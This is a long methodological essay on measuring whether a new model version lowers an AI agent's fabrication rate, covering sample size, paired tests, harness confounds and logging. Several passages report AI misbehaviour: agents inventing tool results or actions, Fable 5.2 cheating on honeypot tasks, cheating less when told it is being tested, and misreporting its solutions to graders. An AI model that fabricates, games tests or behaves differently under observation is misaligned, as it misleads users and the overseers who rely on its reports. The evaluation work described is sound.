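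The correction can be large. Miller found that standard errors for Anthropic models tripled on a reading test with several questions per passage once he allowed for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen the company's original interval enough to include zero.

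Adding sessions from the same few projects helps little. If all 400 sessions came from four projects with 100 each, the same correlation of 0.1 would multiply the variance by 10.9, so the 400 sessions would be equivalent to about 37 independent ones.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

The company can estimate in advance how many sessions it needs. It has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the risk of a false alarm it will accept, and the power, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it exists. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of sessions for each version is

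n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A's rate × (1 − A's rate) + B's rate × (1 − B's rate)] ÷ (A's rate − B's rate)²

The company needs about 745 independent sessions per version to detect a fall from 6% to 3%, or about 1,400 with the grouping described above. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, also a halving, takes about 2,300 independent sessions per version. The gap is a third as large, which alone would require nine times as many sessions, but outcomes vary less from session to session at lower rates, so the number needed only triples. As fabrications become rarer, the company will need more sessions to detect each further halving.

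With 400 sessions per version, a true fall in the fabrication rate from 6% to 3% would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about 54% of the time. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the versions are equal.

Differences that reach statistical significance in small comparisons are also exaggerated. Suppose the true fall were 1.5 points, from 6% to 4.5%. With 400 sessions for each version, an observed fall would have to be about three points to be statistically significant, so any improvement the company declared significant would look at least twice as large as it was.

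The company can review fewer sessions if it chooses ones where the agent has more opportunities to fabricate. If version A fabricated in 20% of sessions where a tool failed, about 200 such sessions per version would be enough to detect a fall to 10%. This would measure how the agent handles failures, and the company would still have to count how often failures occur.

### When the reviewers find nothing

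If the reviewers had found no fabrications in version B's 400 sessions, the true rate could still be above zero. If version B fabricates in a fraction p of sessions, the probability of 400 clean sessions is (1 − p)^400. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.75%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of sessions. For an agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month, a rate of 0.75% would mean about 75 sessions with fabrications each month.

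The limit is higher if only some sessions give the model an opportunity to fabricate. If a tool failed in 60 of the 400 sessions, finding no fabrications in those 60 shows that the rate after a failure is probably below 5%. The limit is also higher if sessions are grouped.

Khurdi shows that one clean run is weak evidence that a model won't cause damage. In the first group of models, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once, but none did so every time. A single run of one of these combinations would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs, so one run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. At that rate, it takes 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

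Zero can also look more impressive than it is in a comparison. If version A fabricated in 3 of 400 sessions and version B in none of 400, the difference could easily be chance. When two identical versions produce three fabrications between them, all three will come from the same version one time in four. Six against zero would be much stronger evidence, because identical versions would split six fabrications that unevenly only about 3% of the time.

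### Running the same tasks under both versions

So far, the two versions have handled different requests, and one could have received more of the difficult ones by luck. Running the same 400 tasks under both versions removes this source of chance. Suppose that the totals are still 24 and 12, and that the results line up like this:

| | B fabricated | B did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated | 6 | 18 | 24 |
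| A did not | 6 | 370 | 376 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

The versions had the same outcome on 376 tasks, so those tasks don't show which version fabricates more. On the remaining 24, only A fabricated in 18 and only B in 6. If the versions were equally prone to fabricate, either one would be equally likely to be the one that fabricated on each of these 24 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). This is the exact McNemar test, which Liu and Han use to compare harnesses. If the same totals had come from different tasks, the p-value would be 0.06. Using the same tasks also narrows the interval for the difference to about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

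The gain comes from the six tasks on which both versions fabricated. If both versions tend to fabricate on the same tasks, chance variation in which tasks arrive affects both totals and cancels when the company subtracts one from the other. If the outcomes were independent, the versions would have only about one such task in common. The split would then be 23 to 11, and the p-value would return to about 0.06.

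Overlap is likely when tasks have fairly consistent outcomes. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), one small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variation within tasks accounted for 34% of the variance that the formula for independent runs implies. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks, which pairing can remove to the extent that the same tasks are difficult for both versions.

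Even with pairing, a very small comparison will often miss a real difference. Liu and Han used 45 hard tasks, and two runs typically disagreed on only about six of them. A comparison of that size would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Live work rarely produces pairs, because each request normally goes to only one version. The company would have to create them, for example by replaying old requests.

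### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the company chose its comparison before looking at the results. Suppose instead that the overall difference is unconvincing, so someone checks 20 teams separately. Even if the two versions are identical, there is about a 64% chance that at least one team will show a difference that passes the 5% threshold, assuming the teams' results are independent. Reporting only that team would present a chance difference as a finding.

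The company could make the same mistake without realising it. It could calculate the rate per session, per claim and per failed tool, and report whichever shows the largest improvement. It could also check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they look significant. With five evenly spaced checks, this raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

The decision to replace version A can bias the comparison. Suppose version A fabricated in a constant 4.5% of sessions, and the company reviewed 400 sessions every month for a year. The average month would have 18 sessions with fabrications, but the worst would probably have about 25. If the company replaced the model because of that month and used it as the baseline, the next month would probably look better even if version B were identical to version A. A live deployment also changes from week to week for reasons other than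 chance, which makes a single bad month an even weaker baseline.

Published comparisons have similar problems. Liu and Han ran one model twice in each of three harnesses on the 445 tasks. In the first run, the harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one was 3.4 points behind another, with a p-value of 0.024 even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. If they had done only the second run, they would have reported a real effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. A single task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and there were no repeated runs to show whether that advantage would last.

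The best protection is to write down the versions, period, denominator, sample size and main comparison before anyone reads the records. If the company wants to make several comparisons, it should correct for all of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair of models it is given, including pairs the user might not have reported. Under Holm's method, one of those it offers, the smallest of 20 p-values must be below 0.0025 to count as significant.

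The company can still look for unexpected patterns, as long as it labels them as unexpected. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka mark which of their results they planned and which they noticed afterwards, and warn that choosing the widest gaps after seeing the data makes those gaps look easier to detect than they are. If version B seems much better for one team, the company can test that claim on the team's next few hundred sessions, leaving out the sessions that suggested it.

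## What a model effect means when the harness is fixed

Even if the reviewers counted fabrications equally well for both versions and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the company still has to decide what "the model caused the gap" would mean. That definition determines which other explanations it has to rule out.

### The rate that nobody observed

Statisticians define the effect of a change by comparing two potential outcomes: what happens to a set of cases with the change, and what would have happened to the same cases without it. Here the cases are the 400 sessions that version B handled, and the reviewers found fabrication in 12 of them. If the company had kept version A, the same analysts would have sent the same requests through the same harness, and some of those sessions would have contained fabrications too. The effect is the difference:

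model effect = fabrication rate with version B − fabrication rate with version A, for the same tasks, operators and harness

The company can observe only version B's rate for these sessions. The effect is −3 percentage points if version A would have fabricated in 24 of them, −1.5 points if it would have fabricated in 18, and zero if it would have fabricated in 12. The 24 recorded sessions in which version A fabricated come from a different set of 400, which the company is substituting for the version A results it can't observe.

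Identical runs can give different results, so each session has a probability of fabrication under each version. The effect is the average difference between those probabilities. Because it is an average, the effect could be −3 points even if version B fabricated less on look-ups and more on reconciliations.

In a simulation, researchers can produce both outcomes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) present AgingBench, a test of agents that keep a memory between sessions. They generated histories of 50 sessions and ran each one twice. The same model maintained the memory throughout one run, while in the other a different model took over the existing memory at session 30. Both runs received the same conversations through the same harness, so the researchers could attribute a consistent difference at session 50 to the swap. They measured how many stored facts went missing,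 not how many the agent fabricated, but an agent could invent a fact where one is missing.

Their design also shows that the phrase "with version B" is ambiguous, because a new model that inherits its predecessor's notes may behave differently from one that starts with an empty memory. A company whose agent has a memory should say which it means.

### What the definition leaves out

This effect is a property of a model in a particular harness. Without a harness there is no query tool and no record, so a model has no rate of invented query results.

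Many individual failures depend on both the model and the harness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects. They found 255 bugs that appeared only when the model responded in a certain way and the harness handled that response badly. In 108 of these, the agent seemed to be working normally and showed no error or warning.

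In one of the silent cases, an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, fabricated actions. It said it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a request, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the harness had no record of any such calls. In another case, Codex summarized a long session and left out the agent's own edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started.

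Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for safeguards in the harness, while developers sometimes blamed the model. Both groups can be right about the same bug. If a failure happens only when the model makes a mistake and the harness lets it through, fixing either one prevents the failure, and there is no correct way to assign each a percentage of the blame. The company can still ask what happens when it changes the model and keeps the harness the same.

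The model effect also differs from the total effect of the upgrade, which includes how people respond to it. Suppose 70% of the analysts' requests are look-ups and 30% are reconciliations. Version A fabricates in 3% of look-ups and 13% of reconciliations, which gives 6% overall. Version B halves both rates, which gives 3%. After a few weeks of better results, the analysts trust the agent more, and reconciliations rise to 60% of their requests. Version B's overall rate rises to 4.5%, although the model is the same.

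The upgrade has then lowered the company's rate by 1.5 points in total, although the model change alone lowers the rate on the original work by 3 points. A manager needs the total effect to know how many invented figures reach the analysts, but judging whether version B is less prone to fabricate on this company's work requires comparing the two versions on the same requests.

### When the size of the effect depends on the harness

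An interaction is a difference between versions whose size or direction depends on something else, such as the harness, the task or the operator. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large interaction in a small test from November 2026. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable received a honeypot task, which offers a tempting shortcut. Some runs used the original prompt, and others added a line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows the share of runs in which the model took the shortcut.

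| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| Prompt with the extra line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The line reduced cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1 and 27 points in Fable 5.2, so the gap between the versions doubled. Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less than Fable 5.1, and with it, 87% less. Each percentage is the effect of the version under one prompt, not the true difference between the models.

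Suppose the company's system prompt tells the agent that reviewers will check its work. Both versions get that sentence, so the harness is identical and the comparison is fair in that respect. But version B might fabricate half as often as version A because of that sentence, and another company running the same two versions without it could see a much smaller improvement.

The evidence is thin, and peralice calls it very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and testing was expensive, so peralice tried only the most revealing prompt change from an earlier study. The line this change adds is blunter than anything a normal deployment would contain. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "very, very paranoid", but peralice changed it after becoming less sure that this was true.

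A separate set of results in the same post makes Fable 5.2's low cheating rates harder to interpret. On a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and almost never on most tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. When peralice skimmed the runs the grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its solutions. It gave numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the differences changed what the code was doing.

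These misreports are fabrications under the record-based definition because they could be checked against the code. A reviewer who relied on the explanations would have accepted them and made the new version look better than it was. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with a weak grader and no planted shortcut. Peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

One possible explanation for the interaction is that the newer model responds more to signs that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos, a related series of models. Investigators examined each model's internal activity for signs that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These results fit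 the explanation, but the audits covered different models, and cheema notes that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Interactions can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts of increasing strictness. Cheating fell from 33.0% overall with no instruction against it to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, but it rose in four models. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under each prompt is based on only 23 runs, and chance may explain some of these four increases. If even one is real, adding a warning to a company's prompt could reduce fabrication in version A but increase it in version B.

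### How a harness can produce fabrications

The prompt is only one part of the harness that can affect the rate. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that a small rule in the code that reads the model's output was behind most of the fabrications in one set of tests. The agents answered questions with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The model wrote its actions as ordinary text, and the harness searched that text for instructions. If it found a line beginning "Final Answer:", it ended the session. A weather question could then go wrong like this:

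1. The model writes a call to the weather tool.
2. Nothing makes it stop there, so it continues and writes a final answer that includes a temperature.
3. The harness finds the final answer and ends the session.
4. The tool never runs, and the user receives a temperature that the model made up.

Gurram counted runs in which the agent obtained no tool output but still reported a result. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These rates are minimums, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge found. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written an action and a final answer together.

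The fault affected some models far more than others, so swapping models in this harness could greatly change the fabrication rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 18.0%, less than half that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company that upgraded from 2.0 to 2.5 would have seen a drop similar to the one in the invented example, and might have concluded that the newer model was more honest.

The details suggest another explanation, which is that Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated less because it called a tool more often. It called no tool in 24% of its runs, against 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When no tool had run, the judge found fabrication in 9 of 12 runs for the newer model (75%) and 131 of 190 for the older one (69%). Twelve runs is a very small sample, but it gives no sign that the newer model fabricated less often when no tool had run. The lower overall rate is still a real effect of the model in this harness,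 and users would have received fewer invented answers. The difference might largely disappear in a harness that waits for the tool.

Gurram suggests three repairs: making the model stop after it writes an action, rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness has not run, and using native function calling. In native function calling, the model returns a tool call in a dedicated format, separate from its text. With this interface, Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%. Gurram does not report the model's fabrication rate under native function calling, but answers invented without a tool call could make up at most the remaining 6.5% of runs, compared with at least 17% in the original harness.

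The same fault made Gemini 2.0 Flash look unusually robust on a different measure. Gurram ran tasks with and without a wrong value in the first tool call, such as Manchester in place of London, and compared the results task by task. The wrong value raised the share of incorrect answers by 22 points across seven models and by 36 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It made almost no difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash because the model ran no tool in 165 of 175 tests, so it rarely made a call that the wrong value could affect.

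Other parts of the harness may matter much less. In a smaller experiment with four OpenAI models, Gurram compared simulated tools with real ones on the same 80 tasks. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the same harness can suit one version better

A long-used harness usually contains adjustments for the model inside it. Suppose version A often failed to filter out cancelled orders, so an engineer added three paragraphs of instructions about them. Version B may not need those instructions, and they may distract it or make it apply the rule where it doesn't belong. Launch guidance for Claude Fable 5, quoted in *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities*, describes prompts written for earlier models as "often too prescriptive" and recommends reviewing them and possibly removing some.

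A new model can also have habits from its training that conflict with the harness. In July 2026, the software developer Armin Ronacher investigated why newer Claude models were making faulty calls to the editing tool in Pi, a harness for coding agents (Ronacher 2026, *Better Models*). The tool takes a list of edits, each containing the old text and its replacement. Unlike older Claude models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added nonexistent fields, such as "requireUnique". Pi rejected those calls and prompted the model to retry. In the faulty calls that Ronacher inspected, the edits themselves were correct.

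The fault depended heavily on context. Ronacher could not reproduce it with a simple request to edit a file, but when he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context halved the failure rate. A strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing fields the tool does not define, eliminated the failures in his tests.

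Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or in something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a different layout, and the harness silently discards fields it does not recognise, so training there would have done little to stop a model from adding them. He can't confirm this, because Anthropic does not publish its training set-up. Whatever the cause, the failures show that a more capable model can be worse at using a particular tool.

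An invented field in a tool call is not a fabrication, since the agent isn't reporting anything to the user. But if the harness rejects the call, the tool call has failed, which creates an opportunity to fabricate. In the earlier example, version A fabricated in 24 of the 120 sessions where a tool failed. Suppose version B fabricates in only 10% of such sessions, but the harness rejects so many of its calls that 240 of its 400 sessions have a failure. Version B then also fabricates in 24 sessions. If the company turned on strict mode and this reduced the number of sessions with a failure to 120, version B would fabricate in 12.

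AgingBench shows how much the fit between model and harness can matter. Zhu and colleagues tested several memory designs, including a consolidating memory, which the model repeatedly rewrites to save space. When Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained this memory throughout, 30% of the facts were missing after 50 sessions. When Haiku 4.5 built the memory and the newer Haiku 5.5 apparently took over at session 30 (the study states the pairing only for its GPT models), the share of stored facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than without the swap.

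Haiku 5.5 was much worse than Haiku 4.5 at maintaining memories in that design, losing 88% of the facts when it did the whole job itself. In a design where the model manages its own notes, Haiku 5.5 did better, losing only 1% while Haiku 4.5 lost 17%. In designs that store information and search it later, without having a model repeatedly rewrite it, changing the model made a difference of at most three points.

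Zhu and colleagues replaced only the model that writes the memory and kept the old one for answering questions, so they did not test a complete upgrade. Their finding still bears directly on the company's case, because an engineer who tried Haiku 5.5 in an existing consolidating memory would have seen a steep decline and might have rejected the model, even though replacing the memory design would have reversed the result.

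### Whether to keep one harness or adapt it

An identical harness may favour one version, which is a good argument for adapting the harness to each. There are also good arguments for keeping it fixed, and the choice changes what the test measures.

Suppose the company writes a revised harness for version B, with shorter instructions and a different tool format, and tests both versions in both harnesses. The figures for the existing harness come from the original example, and all the figures are invented.

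| | Existing harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 24 of 400 (6%) | 28 of 400 (7%) |
| Version B | 12 of 400 (3%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |

Changing the model lowers the fabrication rate by 3 points in the existing harness and by 6 in the revised one. If each of the same two models runs in the harness that suits it, the difference is 5 points.

The main argument for keeping one harness is that the company then knows what it changed. If it moves straight from version A in the existing harness to version B in the revised one, the rate falls from 6% to 1%, but without the other two cells the company can't tell how much of the fall came from the engineers' work. Adapting the harness also has no natural stopping point. A team that spends two weeks tuning it for version B and no time tuning it for version A will probably find that version B is better, partly because of those two weeks.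 If the team tunes on the same sessions it later uses to compare the versions, that will also make version B look better than it is.

People who favour adapting the harness reply that the old one gives version A an advantage, because it has in effect been tuned for that version for months. They add that few organisations would keep running a new model with instructions written for its predecessor. On this view, testing Opus 4.8 in a harness that rejects a fifth of its edits mainly measures a mismatch that an engineer could fix in an afternoon.

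Both arguments are sound, because they concern different decisions. Keeping the existing harness shows what happens if the company changes only the model. Adapting it shows which version would serve the company better after a given amount of engineering. For that comparison to be fair, the company should set the amount of engineering work in advance, allow the same amount for both versions, and test on sessions the engineers have not seen. It can't undo the head start version A has already had, but it can report how large that was.

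Comparing the same model across the two harnesses answers a third question, which is how the revision itself affected the fabrication rate. Here, it lowered version B's rate by two points and raised version A's by one. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) also keeps the model the same while adding tools, skills and other agents around it.

A harness that ends a session before the tool has run, as Gurram's did, is defective for any model, so the company should repair it and test both versions again. Pi's editing tool is a less obvious case because older models used it correctly. A company could reasonably treat strict mode as either a repair or an adaptation, but it should decide which before it sees the results.

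The existing harness is the right one to hold constant for the claim that the new model lowered this company's fabrication rate, because both sets of records came from that harness. The 3-point difference reflects a change of model inside that harness, as long as the harness and the model's settings stayed the same, including any settings the provider can change without telling customers.

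## Checking that only the model changed

The inference also requires version B to have run with the same instructions, tools and limits as version A. An engineer who remembers changing only the model name in the configuration can still be wrong about this, because that change can trigger others.

### What arrives with a new version

A new model version normally has new weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but it may also have new defaults. A request that doesn't mention thinking runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's migration guide. A team that changed only the model name would therefore be comparing a model that answers straight away with one that can reason first.

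Some versions require a change to the harness. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use as unsupported, which means the harness can't make the model call a tool. If the company's harness forced a database query at the start of every session, its engineers would have to remove that rule, and version B could then answer without querying anything.

Developers also update their own harnesses when they release a model, as OpenAI did with Codex alongside GPT-6 Astra. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental feature, released with Astra, that lets the agent keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, where it previously relied on summaries. Agents sometimes invent a result when the harness has trimmed the real one from the context, so this feature could lower the fabrication rate regardless of any effect from the new weights.

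Which of these changes count as "the model" depends on what the company wants to know.

| What changed | Weights alone | Version as served | Whole upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effort and thinking settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's safety filters and fallback rules | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provider's serving software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harness: system prompt, tools, context handling | No | No | Yes |

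A researcher asking whether training made a model more honest needs the first definition, while a manager deciding whether to accept an upgrade may prefer the third. The claim that version B lowered the company's fabrication rate in an unchanged harness relies on the second. Under that definition, a difference in default effort between the versions is part of the effect, but the company should still report it because another organisation may set the effort by hand.

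A version name fixes only some of the items in the middle column. For Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it says the serving infrastructure around the model, such as the request router and the safety classifiers, can change over time.

### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude's responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

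| Change | Start | End | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change, lowering the default effort from high to medium, was deliberate. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users noticed the drop in intelligence, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

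The second began as a way to save money. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code should have deleted the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

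The third was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to be verbose. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent's coding worse.

These changes looked like a general decline because each affected different users at different times. On 1 April, a user who returned to a session after a long break could have had both lower effort and missing reasoning. A user who took no break had only the lower effort, and one who had also set the effort by hand had neither problem. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

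Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems either. The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, so a test that starts a fresh session for each task would not find it. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's daily use all missed it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

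The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The first change ended on different dates for different users. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists the return to high effort on 7 April for API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users. Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got it only in the releases of 20–24 April, according to Anthropic's notes for that week. On 15 April, two people could therefore have run the same model in the same release of Claude Code at different default effort levels.

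Anthropic does not report how any of this affected fabrication. But if a company had built its agent on the Agent SDK, the agent's harness could have changed during March and April even if the company made no changes to its own code.

### A comparison across 16 April

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, added the length limits, and raised Claude Code's default effort to "xhigh", a new level between high and max. If a team using the default settings switched to Opus 4.7 immediately and compared its sessions from just before and just after, any difference could come from any of these three changes.

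| | Opus 4.6, 14 April | Opus 4.7, 17 April |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort | Medium or high, depending on the plan | Extra high |
| Length limits | None | 25 words between tool calls, 100 at the end |
| Latest Claude Code release | 2.1.108 | 2.1.113 |
| Context handling | As before | Could summarise the session too early |

The last row comes from a bug that Anthropic fixed the following week. Claude Code had been using the wrong context window size for Opus 4.7, so it summarised some sessions before it needed to. Any of the differences in the table, the new weights, or a combination of these could cause a change in the fabrication rate between the two days.

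The length limits alone could produce the counts in the hypothetical example. Suppose version A makes ten checkable claims per report, and each has a 0.62% chance of being invented, independently of the others. About 6% of sessions will then contain at least one invented claim. If a length limit cuts reports to five claims, that share falls to about 3%, even though each claim is still just as likely to be invented.

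A length limit could also raise the fabrication rate. To stay under 100 words, an agent might omit the warning that a figure is doubtful, which would turn what Sethi and colleagues call a hedged response into a fabrication.

The team could remove some of this confusion by comparing only sessions from 16 to 20 April, when the length limits applied to both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Effort is harder to match. Opus 4.6 has no xhigh level, so the team would have to run both versions at high. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the effort levels as recalibrated, so "high" may not produce the same amount of thinking in both.

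### When another model answers

Sometimes the model named in the configuration isn't the one that wrote the report. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safety classifiers to screen requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code sent flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written each answer.

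Fallback was common in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 fell back on about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, because the classifiers flagged particular subjects.

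In the invented example, suppose an older model answered 40 of version B's 400 sessions and fabricated in 6 of them. Version B itself then fabricated in 6 of the other 360, or 1.7%. The 3% rate still describes what the analysts received after the switch, but half of the fabrications came from another model. The company also can't simply compare 1.7% with version A's 6%, because removing the flagged sessions takes certain kinds of request out of version B's record but not version A's.

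On the API, a flagged request returns a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to tell which model answered, and a simple log could get this wrong in two ways:

- *A switch in mid-answer.* When the harness receives an answer piece by piece, the first message names the model it requested. If a classifier stops that model partway, the fallback model continues the text. A log that saves only the first name will credit the whole answer to the wrong model.
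- *A switch that persists.* After a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers lack the usual marker of a handoff, because no model declined anything on that turn. The model field and the list of attempts in the usage data still identify the model that answered.

Switching models mid-answer might create an opportunity to fabricate. The fallback model receives the text the first model wrote but not its other output, such as tool calls, so it could read "I'll check the March figures" without seeing the query.

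In Anthropic's apps and Claude Code, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so an analyst can trigger a switch without typing anything unusual. The fallback model has also changed since June, when Opus 4.8 handled all the flagged requests that had a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 for biology and AI development, and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

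Safety filters can change how a version behaves even if its name stays the same. Mercor, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 again after Anthropic withdrew it and re-released it with more safeguards. Its score for debugging from operational data fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on a separate set of agent tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A company using Fable 5 for both kinds of work would have needed to treat the original and the re-release as different versions.

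Some organisations split work between several models by design. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, studied Claude Code at a company where DeepSeek, an open-weights model, served about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%. The logs recorded the model behind each call, but Pinto had not traced each of the agent's hypotheses to the model that produced it, so he rightly made no claim about whether a different model would have avoided the agent's mistakes.

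### Permitted changes that look like a different model

A change of model might be detectable from the agent's behaviour. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for customers who suspect that a coding service is secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The usual test compares the service's answers with answers collected from the advertised model in one standard configuration, and a clear difference counts as evidence of substitution.

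The researchers ran an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. Some turned reasoning on or off, and others added a system prompt or project notes, or stored the weights at lower precision. When the researchers compared each service with the default configuration alone, they falsely accused 68.6% of the honest ones. When they accepted a match with any of the nine, the figure fell to 1.4%. For seven other models, false-accusation rates ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with one reference configuration and from 0% to 7.1% with all permitted configurations.

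When measurements of the agent's behaviour on its tasks were used, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the single-reference test's average false-accusation rate on the open models from 23.7% to 37.0%. The honest services did behave differently from the reference, and the larger sample made that difference easier to detect. Similarly, if the company also ran version B at a higher effort, reviewing 4,000 sessions per version instead of 400 would measure the combined effect of the model and effort changes more precisely, but would not separate them.

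Changing an agent's settings can also affect its behaviour more than changing the model's weights. Three of the permitted configurations moved the agent's behaviour further from the default than did three altered copies of the model, one of them compressed to 4-bit precision. But when Claude Opus 5 was substituted for Opus 5.5, Lu and colleagues could not tell the two apart by their behaviour on coding tasks, even with the largest sample. They could detect the substitution only by adding separate test questions.

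The measurements cover behavior such as the order in which an agent inspects, edits and tests code, so 68.6% is not the chance of misattributing a change in fabrication. But the finding means the company can't work out what changed from the agent's behavior, so it needs to have recorded the configuration at the time.

### What to record for each session

The company should start keeping these records before it replaces version A, because it may be unable to recover the details afterwards.

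| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | The identifier the server returned, as well as the one the harness requested |
| Effort | The value sent with each request, and the number of tokens the model generated |
| Prompts and tool definitions | A hash of each, and one copy of every distinct text |
| Harness | The exact version, including any kit it depends on |
| Fallbacks | Every attempt, with the model that made it and the reason for the switch |
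| Time | The start and end of the session, and the time of each request |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Changing a single character almost certainly changes the code, so the company can compare hashes to check thousands of sessions for an altered prompt without reading them. It needs the saved copies to see what changed. Prompts often include the date or the user's name, so the company should hash the fixed part separately, or every session will appear to have a new prompt.

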